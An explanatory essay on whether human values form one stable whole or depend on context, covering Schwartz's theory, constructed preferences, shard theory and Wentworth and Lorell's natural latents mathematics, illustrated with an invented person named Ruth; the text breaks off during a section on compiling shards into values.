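# Do human values form one stable whole, or do they depend on context?

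## What the question asks

Human values are what people care about and act for, such as fairness, safety, family, comfort and freedom. Psychologists measure them with questionnaires, economists infer them from purchases, and legislators appeal to them when they write laws. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now try to build systems that learn them. All this work assumes that there is something to measure, infer or learn, but scholars disagree about what it is. Some think each person has a single stable set of values that shows up in everything they say and do. Others think that values change with the situation, or that people often have no settled preference until someone asks for one.

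Suppose Ruth, a payroll manager, tells her friends that climate change worries her more than anything else in politics. She flies to Spain twice a year and buys the cheapest clothes she can find. At work she stays late, unpaid, to help new colleagues, and she once reported a man she liked for padding his mileage claims. At the last election she voted for the party that promised to cut fuel tax. What she says suggests that she cares about nature, while her spending suggests that she values thrift and pleasure. Helping new colleagues suggests kindness, and reporting the man suggests that she puts honesty above loyalty. Her vote seems to favour the household budget.

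Perhaps all of this comes from one set of values, and a friend who knew Ruth well enough could explain how. Ruth might think, for example, that fuel tax hurts the poor and does nothing for emissions. Or perhaps there is no fact about what Ruth values overall, only facts about what she values among friends, at the checkout and at her desk.

### Value, preference, desire and norm

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz lists the features of values that most theorists accept. On his account, values are beliefs closely tied to emotion. They refer to goals a person finds desirable and apply beyond any particular action or situation, and people use them as standards for judging conduct and policies. Each person also ranks their values, so two people who both value security and adventure can still live very differently.

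A preference compares options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Ruth can value thrift in general, but she prefers this jumper to that one. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines preference more strictly, as a judgement that one thing is better than another all things considered. On his account, Ruth's preference for the cheap jumper would already reflect its price, its warmth and her view of the factory. This makes it hard to infer values from preferences, because many different mixtures of values could lead to the same purchase. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) argues against Hausman that economics can do without an explicit definition of preference.

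Desire is a pull that a person feels. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), comes close to equating values with desire in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025). He takes a person's values to be roughly whatever arouses yearning when she imagines it. One reader replied that helping sick friends is one of his considered values, yet the thought of driving over with their groceries arouses no yearning and mostly annoys him. The reply seems right about how people ordinarily use the word "values". People also crave things they would rather not want, such as cigarettes.

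Norms belong to groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes them as informal rules that shared expectations keep in place. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a norm provided they expect others to follow it and believe others think they should. People can therefore follow a norm they would rather not have. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving Ik hunter-gatherers hunted alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. Ruth might work unpaid evenings out of kindness, or only because of an office norm that senior staff don't leave first.

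Norms can also turn into values. Another reader of *Human Values ≠ Goodness* described a twelve-year-old girl who loves a style of dress because older teenagers wear it, but rolls her eyes when her parents praise kindness. Both messages came from other people, but she came to value only the first. Wentworth agreed that something counts as a person's own value once it arouses the feeling by itself, wherever it came from. So a value's social origin is not evidence that it is fake or shallow.

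### Inferring what nobody can observe

Saying that values lie "behind" conduct treats them as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that people infer because it explains patterns in what they do observe. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses the example of a loaded die. Players see only the rolls. After a few hundred rolls they can estimate the bias, and a player who knew the bias exactly would learn nothing about the next roll by studying the earlier ones. If Ruth's values work like this, they correspond to the bias, and her remarks, purchases and votes correspond to the rolls.

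The comparison with a loaded die makes values seem a little more concrete than they are, since anyone can cut a die open and find the lead. The statistician Brian Everitt warned in 1984 that investigators tend to name a latent variable and then treat it as if it existed in its own right. In the passage, which *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) reproduces, verbal ability is shorthand for the fact that scores on certain tests are correlated. Everitt still thought such variables could be extremely useful to a scientist with a theory to test. So a single variable might summarise Ruth's behaviour well even if nothing in her brain corresponds to it. Wentworth and Lorell somewhat narrow the gap between a useful summary and a real thing by giving conditions under which one observer's latent variable must be recoverable from any rival observer's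 variable that explains the same observations.

Theorists disagree about what values are. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, keep Schwartz's definition of basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory treats values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", in the words of *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

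Under both definitions, situations activate values. For Schwartz, a job offer may activate achievement, and a car accident may activate security. The definitions differ on what gets activated. Schwartz describes a general goal with a fairly steady rank among the person's other goals, whereas a shard is an influence that the person learned in certain contexts and that may not operate outside similar ones.

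### Three umpires

In 1990, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used an old baseball joke to explain the possibilities, and Slovic quotes it at the start of *The Construction of Preference* (1995). Three umpires describe how they judge pitches. The first calls them as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third objects that "they ain't nothing till I call them."

For Tversky and Thaler, the umpire who calls pitches as he sees them stands for the idea that values exist, like body temperature, and that people perceive them as best they can and may report them with some bias. The umpire who calls pitches as they are stands for the idea that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third, sceptical umpire stands for the idea that people commonly construct a value or preference while answering. Tversky and Thaler thought this last idea fitted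 the experiments best.

The joke separates the question of whether Ruth has a value before anyone asks from the question of how well she knows it. If her values are like her body temperature, she has them but can't easily tell what they are, so a questionnaire gives a rough measure and her conduct may give a better one. Wentworth takes this view of whatever values people have, writing that they lack easy introspective access to them. If her values are like the multiplication table, she knows them and a researcher can simply ask.

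Even the sceptical umpire concedes that the ball crossed the plate at some height before he made the call. He denies only that it was already a strike. Similarly, someone who thinks Ruth constructs her preferences can grant that she brings memories, tastes and habits to the task.

### Four views and their predictions

The rival positions are easier to tell apart when we compare their predictions about a specific choice. Suppose Ruth's employer asks her to choose between two pension funds that differ only in that one excludes oil companies and charges a higher fee. She has never faced this choice before.

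On the **unified view**, a person has one stable set of values, which speech, choice and conduct all express. If one forecaster studied only Ruth's shopping and another only her conversation, they should infer the same values and make the same prediction about the pension. Where her record seems to conflict, the cause must be something other than her values, such as underestimating what a flight emits or being unable to afford the better coat. Such explanations are reasonable for real people, but they risk making the view empty, because with enough mistakes and constraints to appeal to, a defender can fit one set of values to any record. A forecast therefore tests the view only if the forecaster makes it before Ruth chooses.

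On the **several-latents view**, a person has a small number of stable values that conflict, and she trades them off. Schwartz's original theory lists ten values, and the 2012 revision lists nineteen. Schwartz (2022) describes conflicts such as those between power and universalism, or tradition and hedonism, as nearly universal. On the pension form, Ruth's care for nature conflicts with her care for money, so a forecaster needs to know how much weight she gives to each, and can ignore her kindness to new colleagues.

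This view differs from the unified view in what each piece of evidence can reveal, even though a list of values with fixed weights is itself one object. If a single object shows in everything Ruth does, a large enough batch of any one kind of evidence should reveal all of it. If she has several separate values, each batch reveals only the ones at stake, so no number of shopping receipts will show how she ranks honesty against loyalty.

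The **context-indexed view** holds that values are stable within a type of situation but differ between types. On this view, the best guide to Ruth's pension choice is what she did with other financial forms at her desk. Her dinner-table remarks about the climate predict her remarks at the next dinner well, but little else. Shard theory fits most naturally with this view. Defenders of the context-indexed view need a way to sort situations into types before they look at the behaviour, since otherwise they can explain away every inconsistency by adding a new type.

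According to the **construction view**, people form many preferences only when a question or choice calls for them, putting them together from cues. Ruth's preference among pension funds should then depend a good deal on small features of the form, such as which fund comes first, which one the provider has preselected, and whether she has to choose a fund or state what each is worth to her. This contradicts procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should give the same ordering. Slovic reviews nearly three decades of experiments in which that principle fails.

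The word "constructed" blurs the last two views. In *Values and preferences* (2011), Warren, McGraw and Van Boven point out that it can mean that a preference changes across contexts or that a person calculates it while choosing. They argue that all preferences are constructed in the first sense, because context affects nearly every step of judgement. How much a person calculates depends on their goals, mental limits and experience. Either property can occur alone. Someone who always tips waiters and never tips taxi drivers is responding to context without calculating. Reasoning afresh from the same principles each time takes a lot of calculation, but it may lead to the same answer in every context.

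One answer doesn't have to cover every preference. Ruth may have dreaded debt since childhood but had no opinion about pension funds until the form arrived. Simonson, a critic of the construction view, argued that many demonstrations of construction could result from the experimenters' methods combined with people's difficulty in judging absolute values. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a reply to Simonson, ends by calling for research that combines constructed preferences with "inherent" ones.

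### Why it matters for machines that learn values

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that different minds modelling the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth conjectures that most physical systems have short summaries like this, that human concepts are these summaries, and that many kinds of learner will find them.

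If so, a machine trained to predict the world would come to share the concepts that people care about, such as trees and other people, and its designers could refer to those concepts precisely. That would remove a large obstacle to teaching it what people want, but it would not settle whether those wants form a stable whole. A machine could understand "oil company", "fee" and "retirement" perfectly and still find no stable fact about how Ruth weighs them. Wentworth treats these as separate questions, and in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* he concedes that nobody really knows whether human values are "A Thing at all".

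The four views also imply different machine designs. On the unified view, any large record of Ruth's behaviour will do as training data. On the context-indexed view, the machine must also learn which situation each record came from. On the construction view, the designers partly determine the answer by choosing how to ask. Some alignment writers have already stopped treating human values as a single object to be found. A commenter on *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the search for one true utility function (a single numerical ranking of all outcomes) and wants machines to study human values cautiously, as a soft science.

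Agreement between a machine's concepts and a person's may also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares it to the resemblance between sharks and dolphins, which have similar shapes because both have to move fast through water. Image classifiers agree with people about apples, but a little carefully chosen noise in the picture can make them label an apple a toaster. A machine's concept of "good" might likewise match the human one in ordinary cases but diverge under pressure. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) adds that current systems learn from a world that human instruments and theories have already filtered. Their agreement with people could reflect that shared filter.

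### Unified, shared and good

People often use the phrase "human values" to cover three claims: that a single person's values are unified, that different people share the same values, and that the values are good. Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Whether a person's values are consistent is a separate question from whether other people share them. A miser and a philanthropist may each have consistent values but agree on none of them, while everyone in a village may feel the same unresolved tension between custom and novelty. Schwartz reports that samples from 67 nations show much the same pattern of compatible and opposing values, but that individuals differ substantially in how much importance they attach to each value. *Values* (2015) notes that researchers can study the values of a society as well as those of a person. A country's laws, for example, might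 express a steady commitment to equality even though few of its citizens put equality first.

Whether someone's values are good is also a separate question from whether they are stable. Wentworth uses the word "Goodness" for whatever messages people spread about what others should value, and he thinks these match actual human values rather badly. A reader of *Human Values ≠ Goodness* tested this with the example of a sadist who enjoys torturing animals although everyone has taught him it is wrong. Wentworth answered that the sadist would still have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping his friends. But he accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed such torture, by their own values they should do a lot of it. Many philosophers would dispute that "should". Either way, the sadist's values could be as stable and coherent as anyone's, and that wouldn't give anyone else a reason to help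 him.

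## A mathematical test for one underlying variable

Two people who know Ruth well might predict her behavior equally well but think about her differently. Her sister thinks of her as honest. Her manager has never considered her character and relies on detailed memories of what she did in the past. If honesty does underlie Ruth's conduct, the manager's memories ought to contain it in some form. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this must be true under certain conditions.

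The test assumes two observers, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to what they will observe. They also divide the observations into the same parts, such as X₁ (Ruth's conduct last year) and X₂ (her conduct this year), but they may disagree about everything behind the observations. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the problem that two models can make identical predictions but have completely different internal parts. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks a string of numbers comes from rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers just as well with a large neural network. Alice wants to know whether the die's bias must be somewhere inside Bob's network.

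### Mediation and redundancy

Alice's latent variable, written Λ (the Greek letter lambda), has to meet two conditions. The first is mediation. For someone who knows Λ, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

So whatever the two parts have in common, they have in common because of Λ.

The second condition, redundancy, is that each part alone determines Λ. In a photograph of a red bicycle, for example, almost any small patch of the bicycle's frame reveals its colour. Real evidence is rarely that clear, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about how a fair coin will land. H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who has seen only Xᵢ. Redundancy holds to within an error ε if H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i. This is demanding, because a single uninformative part breaks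 it.

A natural latent meets both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Redundancy holds because any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Mediation holds because, once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in a distant chunk, since countless collisions have scrambled all other information. The chunks must be some distance apart because neighbouring molecules have only just collided.

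Either condition is easy to meet alone. A complete record of X₁ always mediates between X₁ and X₂, since someone who has the record can learn nothing more about X₁ from X₂. The fact that Ruth is human is perfectly redundant, since every observation of her reveals it, but it doesn't explain why her acts resemble one another. Few variables meet both conditions, because a mediator has to contain everything the parts share and a redundant variable can contain nothing else.

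### Why any rival model must contain it

The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Bob's latent Λ mediates between two parts, X₁ and X₂, and Alice's latent Λ′ is redundant across them. Both parts contain the information about Λ′, and they share only what comes through Λ, so Λ must also contain the information about Λ′.

The proof makes this precise by computing Λ′ twice, once from X₁ and once from X₂. Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so the two copies of Λ′ are independent as well. But the copies are always equal. Two quantities can be both independent and always equal only if neither of them varies, so someone who knows Λ has no uncertainty left about Λ′. When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

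H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε(mediation) + 2ε(redundancy)

So if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's fully explains the connection between the two parts, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of his, though his may contain more information. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how they express the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of latent gives Alice this assurance. Bob can use any mediator, including X₁ itself. So if Alice's latent is to be a function of Bob's whichever mediator he chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂ alone, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition. Suppose Ruth's manager explains her behaviour this year entirely by what he remembers of last year. His model is certain to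 contain her sister's idea of Ruth's honesty only if last year's conduct alone reveals it.

### Tossing a coin two thousand times

In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which face came up more often, then does the same again. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between the two batches with no error. The first batch's majority face is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of possible coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, for which the second batch predicts the first batch's majority little better than a guess.

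The errors add up to 0 + 2 × 0.058, so by the theorem, Carol's uncertainty about the majority face is at most about 0.12 bits if she knows the bias. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero.

The redundant variable here is only a coarse one, "mostly heads" or "mostly tails". The exact bias is less redundant. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates how much a second run of die rolls would add to what an observer learned about the bias from a first run of the same length. The second run doubles the data and so halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information however long the runs are. Two people with separate long records of Ruth can agree that she is mostly honest, but each could still learn a little more from the other about exactly how honest she is. The missing half bit matters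 little in practice, because it concerns ever finer decimal places as the records lengthen.

More generally, perfect natural latents are rare because even slight noise can rule them out. In *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, two observers each receive a copy of the same coin toss, except that with probability 1% the second observer's copy is replaced by a fresh random toss. The copies still share 0.955 bits of information, but a constant is now the only variable that both observers can work out with certainty from their own copies. Conduct is much noisier, so we shouldn't expect Ruth's values to pass the test exactly. The unified view therefore has to be a claim about how small the errors are.

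### One trait and many acts

As an invented example, suppose a person is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. An honest person acts honestly 60% of the time and a dishonest person 40% of the time, so honesty has a real but weak influence on each act. Suppose also that the acts are independent given the trait, so that mediation holds exactly.

A single act reveals very little. Someone who sees Ruth return a lost purse should think it 60% likely that she is honest. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0.97 bits when p is 0.6. The observer started with one bit of uncertainty, so seeing the act removed only 0.03 bits. Two acts by the same person agree just 52% of the time. The theorem limits a rival's uncertainty about the trait to 2 × 0.97 = 1.94 bits, which is no help because the trait contains only one bit.

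Now suppose she watches 101 acts and judges the trait by the majority. She will be wrong about 2% of the time, which leaves at most about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the trait. The true figure is lower, because a lopsided count is stronger evidence than a narrow one. Two separate batches of 101 acts have the same majority about 96% of the time. Any rival model that fully explains the connection between the batches must now determine the trait to within about 0.28 bits.

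So redundancy can hold fairly well for batches of acts even when it fails badly for the single acts in them. This means that weak agreement between one act and the next does not disprove the unified view of values. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly people's acts agree. Wentworth and Lorell recommend batches for a related reason. The error bound they prove grows with the number of observations, so they prefer to treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two observations of 500 rolls each.

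### Honest at home, honest at work

Suppose instead that each person has two independent traits, honesty at home and honesty at work. Each act matches the trait for the place where it happens with probability 0.6, as before. The table gives the remaining uncertainty, out of one bit for each trait.

| Evidence | Honesty at home | Honesty at work |
|---|---|---|
| One act at home | 0.97 | 1 |
| 101 acts at home | at most 0.14 | 1 |
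| 101 acts at work | 1 | at most 0.14 |
| 101 acts at home and 101 at work | at most 0.14 | at most 0.14 |

Two batches from home, or two from work, agree as often as they did when there was only one trait. But a home batch and a work batch are unrelated, however large they are. The context-indexed view predicts this pattern.

In this example, the theorem rules out a deeper, general honesty behind both traits, which a defender of the unified view might propose. The home and work batches are independent, so a constant is enough to mediate between them. If each batch determined some further variable to within ε, that variable could therefore contain at most 2ε bits in total. As the batches grow, ε shrinks towards zero, and so does the amount of information a general honesty could contain.

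The last row of the table shows a misleading result. If a researcher puts 101 home acts and 101 work acts into every batch, each batch determines both traits, and the pair of traits passes the test as a single natural latent. The researcher would find one stable object behind all of Ruth's conduct, but only because every batch mixes the two contexts. A test of the unified view therefore has to keep the contexts separate.

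Most people are probably somewhere between these two examples, with some general honesty and some habits that belong to one place. A single latent variable can't describe this well. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains a theory by Sam Eisenstat that allows a separate latent for every subset of the observations. Ruth could then have one latent behind everything she does, another behind her conduct at home and a third behind her conduct at work. If the traits are independent, the latent behind everything is empty. In the ideal case, each observation determines every latent that bears on it, and two observers who both reach this case will agree about the latents in a precise sense. A natural latent is the special case with a single latent behind all the observations.

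The same pattern would appear if Ruth's acts at home tested her kindness and her acts at work tested her punctuality. That would support the several-latents view, which doesn't require any value to change with the situation. The mathematics can only show which observations share information. To tell the two views apart, a researcher needs an independent reason to think that the acts in both places call for the same value.

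### When two acts share another cause

Mediation held in these examples only because the acts had nothing in common except the trait. On Ruth's actual days, her acts have other things in common. If she is in a good mood on Tuesday, she may be generous to a colleague at ten and to a beggar at noon. If her manager is in the room all afternoon, everything she does then has the same audience.

Suppose an honest person acts honestly 90% of the time when watched and 30% when not, a dishonest person does so 70% and 10% of the time, and each is watched half the time. On average, each act still matches the trait with probability 0.6. But if two acts are either both watched or both unwatched, an honest person does both honestly 45% of the time, compared with 36% if the acts were independent. Even if we already know the trait, each act gives us about 0.10 bits of information about the other. When honesty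 was the only link between two acts, they shared only about 0.001 bits.

Bigger batches solved the redundancy problem, but they make the mediation problem worse. Suppose the manager either watches both batches throughout or is absent throughout. A researcher can then tell fairly clearly from one batch of 101 acts whether he was there, and so can predict the other batch well. The mediation error rises from 0.10 bits to nearly one bit. Adding the audience to the latent variable could restore mediation, and the pair "honest, and watched" would then come close to being a natural latent, but whether the manager is watching is a fact about his schedule rather than about a person's values.

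A better remedy is to collect the acts on different days and in front of different people. If being watched varies independently from one act to the next, the acts are again independent given the trait. Similarly, a physicist measuring a gas would compare distant chunks rather than neighbouring ones. But varying the audience also varies the context. If the agreement between batches disappears, the audience may have been its only source, or Ruth may have one kind of honesty in company and another when alone.

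### Acts that demand different amounts of honesty

Honesty probably comes in degrees, and some acts demand more of it than others. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (the symbol ∃ means "there exists") gave room temperature as a comparison. It affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. If the two always go together, then once you have checked one, you would learn almost nothing more about the temperature by checking the other. But you couldn't work out the exact temperature from either.

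Temperature is then a "stochastic" natural latent, meaning that once you have either observation, the other adds no information about the temperature. For a "deterministic" natural latent, the condition is stricter, and each observation alone must determine its value. In the temperature example, this would be a coarser variable, such as whether the temperature is above or below a certain threshold.

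In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that whenever a stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one does too, but the proof contained an error. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, supplied a computer-checked proof. It shows that the deterministic latent's total error is at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's. The multiple was 1,771 at first, and later work reduced it to 96. Even at 96, the bound is useful for a one-bit trait only if the stochastic latent's errors add up to about a hundredth of a bit or less. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true multiple is close to 2.

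The example works only if the mirror and the skin respond at about the same temperature. Human conduct often doesn't meet this condition. Ruth would lose a few coins by handing back extra change, but she could lose a friend by reporting a man she likes. Someone moderately honest would do the first and not the second. Both acts would then depend on how honest she is, but seeing her hand back the change wouldn't show whether she would report him. So a researcher who looks for a single yes-or-no trait behind two very different acts may find nothing, even if one graded value influences both.

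### Whether human values pass the test

Nobody has shown that a natural latent exists over Ruth's conduct or anyone else's. Wentworth and Lorell say that a given set of observations may not have one, even approximately, and their theorem describes what follows if one exists. They cite signs that different minds often converge on the same concepts, such as babies learning words from a handful of examples, but that is evidence about concepts in general. Values are unlikely to be simpler than ordinary concepts such as cars and trees, which, according to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, probably need more complicated structures built from several latents under different conditions.

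Wentworth's position has become more cautious. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he considered the objection that values are a jumble of rules of thumb left behind by evolution, so many kinds of mind are unlikely to share a concept of them. He answered that trees are a biological jumble too, yet "tree" is a natural abstraction because it summarises what we can learn from one tree about distant trees. He expected humans to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that many kinds of system trained to predict the world would develop a simple internal representation of human values.

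He later said that he really endorsed a narrower claim, that the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He raised his confidence in this claim to at least 85%. On *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, he said that he cares about his trousers, windows and trees, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. This makes learning what people want a much smaller problem, since a machine can ignore nearly all the physical detail of the world. He called himself agnostic about whether values themselves are a natural abstraction. The argument against it that he gave the most weight to was that values can differ widely between distant cultures.

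Wentworth said the earlier post explained the distinction badly. But the post's comparison with branching patterns is plainly about values, not their inputs, so he seems to have also given up part of the argument. The narrower claim is also compatible with all four views of Ruth, since sharing her concepts doesn't determine how she weighs them.

One commenter said the stronger claim might mean either of two things. Human values might be like a sphere, a simple shape that almost any intelligent species would think of, or like the shape of a human body, which a species might not think of on its own but would soon need a concept of if it dealt with humans. The commenter thought that values are more like the human body, and that there may be several valid answers to what a particular person values. If so, a machine could learn what people mean by "human values" even if there is no single correct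 account of Ruth's values.

Wentworth also offered a rough check for natural abstractions, which is whether people can usually grasp what you mean from a few examples, without a formal definition. There is some reason to trust this check. On AXRP, he pointed out that a child learns "apple" from one or two examples, even though testing every conceivable way of sorting pictures into apples and non-apples would take an astronomical number. The child must already expect some groupings and not others. Wentworth thought that "human values" obviously passed the check, whereas people usually misunderstand "evolutionary fitness" until somebody defines it.

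Another commenter replied that an incoherent notion could also pass the check. Most people share the idea of a perfectly fair voting system, even though the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no system for ranking three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Wentworth accepted this, and added that nobody would ever see data supporting the existence of such an impossible object. That seems right, but it means the check can't replace the data. People understand one another when they talk about Ruth's values, and would do so even if she had no single set of them.

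Even if researchers found a natural latent over Ruth's conduct, they would still have to work out what it was, because it might not be one of her values. Her income, for example, is not a value, but it affects almost everything she buys. A few months of receipts might be enough to estimate it, and once someone knew it, one batch of receipts might not help them much in predicting the next. Income could then meet both conditions better than thrift or kindness does.

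## Theories of how a person's values form

If we knew how Ruth acquired her values, we would have a better idea of which situations she would show them in. Someone who learned honesty in a few kinds of situation might show it mainly in those, while someone with an inborn concern for fairness might show it everywhere. Much of the recent theorising comes from AI alignment researchers, who publish it in blog posts and support it more with general findings from neuroscience than with their own experiments.

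### A baby and a juice pouch

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, rests on three assumptions about the brain. First, most of its circuits start with roughly random wiring and get their contents from learning. Second, much of that learning is predicting what the senses will pick up next, which gradually gives the brain a model of the world. Third, the brain also learns by reinforcement, so whatever leads to a reward becomes more likely to happen again. Genes supply the circuits that produce reward, and Pope and Turner think these circuits are crude. For example, one might respond to sugar on the tongue.

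Their main example is a baby who grabs a pouch of juice by chance and takes a sip. The sugar triggers a reward, and his brain strengthens whatever thoughts and movements came just before it, a process machine-learning researchers call credit assignment. The next time he sees a pouch, he is more likely to grab it. Through later rewards, he learns to move around to find a pouch, and then to work out where one might be when he can't see any. By then he has a juice shard, a learned influence that becomes active when he sees juice, thinks of it, or is in a situation like those where he got it before. CHAI describes friendship growing in the same way. A friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke.

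Several shards can be active at once, and Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for plans. Each active shard makes the person more likely to adopt the kind of plan that used to lead to its reward, and the person follows the plan with the most support. One reader noticed a similar arrangement in the lamprey, a primitive fish. Separate regions of its brain each send a signal for one behaviour, such as mating or fleeing, to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest signal through and blocks the others.

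On this theory, we should expect people to be inconsistent. If most of Ruth's rewards for helping came from grateful faces, a lost new colleague at her desk would activate the shard strongly, and a garment worker in a factory she has never seen would hardly activate it at all. She would then be kind at work and indifferent to garment workers when she shops, without making a mistake about her own values. The theory also explains why people don't simply chase pleasure. The baby's shard steers him towards juice rather than the reward signal itself. An adult considering a very pleasant drug will think of his children and his job, and the shards those thoughts activate may count against taking it.

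### Whether genes can refer to ideas

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues against the theory that evolution built values in directly, giving people dedicated circuits for fearing death and loving their families. The argument starts with a comparison to AI. If engineers want to train a system to value trees, it will have a concept of a tree after training, but they can't tell beforehand which of its internal connections will hold that concept. So they can't write a program in advance that reads off the system's estimate of how many trees there are.

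Turner thinks that genes face the same obstacle. People learn the idea of death, and it probably ends up in a different place in each brain, since even the broad areas that process language vary from person to person. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone thinks about death. The same goes for thoughts about cheating on a partner, or about money already spent on a failing project. But genes can specify a circuit that responds to cute faces, because the nerve cells leading from the eye are in predictable places. Turner concludes that genes specify only fairly simple things like this, the brain's general layout, and its learning settings, so values and biases must come mostly from learning.

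Turner considers whether concepts form in predictable places in the brain after all, with the idea of a person always forming near the circuits that recognise shapes. But in people blind from birth, brain areas take on very different functions. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss their idea of a person, and they would lack whatever concern for others the circuit normally produces. Turner assumes that blind people care about others as much as anyone does, so he doubts that such a circuit matters or even exists.

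A reviewer of the post objected that animals had working circuits for fear and hunger long before they had a cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex receives signals from the body and learns to predict them. When someone thinks about a stranger with a weapon, the old fear circuits respond, so the learned idea is linked to inborn circuits even though no gene specifies where the brain stores it. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that such links exist for abstract concepts. The objection seems strong for danger, food and sex, which have obvious effects on the body, and weaker for abstract concepts like fairness.

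Turner's own confidence has changed considerably. He first put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at 4%, then raised it to 8% after a conversation with another researcher. He lowered it to 3% after reading about a 1950s dispute over newborn chicks. Konrad Lorenz had called their pecking innate, but other research traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. In 2024 he raised it to 30% because of gradient routing, a new machine-learning technique that lets designers steer some of what a network learns into a chosen region. He thought genes might do something similar. At those odds, the argument gives a reason to doubt that people have detailed inborn values, but it can't rule them out.

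### Heritability, originality and precision

Twin studies suggest that political attitudes and biases are partly heritable, and critics ask how genes could influence opinions about tax if genes can't encode the concept of tax. Turner answers that mathematical ability is also heritable, although our ancestors had little use for it and probably evolved no special circuit for it. Genes could affect how quickly a brain region learns, or how its cells first connect, and that region might later handle mathematics. Genes could influence values in a similarly indirect way.

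This answer removes the contradiction, but then the heritability of values is not evidence for or against shard theory unless someone specifies which learning settings matter. The inborn part also can't be trivial, since a dog and a child who grow up in the same house end up valuing very different things. One commenter guessed that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

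Another critic thought most of shard theory was at least approximately true but not new. He said the true parts were already in the literature on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a machine for predicting its own inputs, and in models of the mind as a group of competing agents. The new parts, such as the genome argument, seemed confused to him. If he is right, Pope and Turner deserve less credit for originality, but their view gains support because others reached it independently.

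A bigger problem is that shard theory is imprecise. Nobody has given it a mathematical form. A sympathetic reader asked how many neurons make up a shard, whether that number changes, and whether a neuron can move from one shard to another. Without some way of identifying shards in advance, a defender can invent one to explain any act after it happens. The theory does predict that whatever activates a shard should resemble the circumstances of earlier rewards. One defender pointed out that people obey cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, and that the theory would be hard to defend if they became just as obedient around chihuahuas, but that result would be a problem for almost any theory of learning.

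There is some direct evidence that rewards make people respond to particular cues. In experiments by Anderson and colleagues (2016), people searched for coloured circles, some of which earned them money. Their attention was later drawn to the colours that had earned money, and the effect was larger in people whose brains released more dopamine. But people can also direct their attention by thinking about their goals, and they learn a great deal from imitation and instruction. Someone on a diet may reach for juice, remember the diet and take water, then remember reading that strict diets are bad for her and relax a little. Shard theory does less to explain how she connects what she learned in different places.

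### Compiling shards into values

Ruthenis, another alignment writer, accepts that people have shards but thinks people's behaviour changes too quickly for shards to be the whole explanation. Someone who has given to local causes since childhood may read some utilitarian philosophy and start sending the money abroad. Any utilitarian shard would be new and weak, yet the person abandons a habit that is decades old. People under a totalitarian government can also act out whatever values the authorities demand, without having acquired shards for them.

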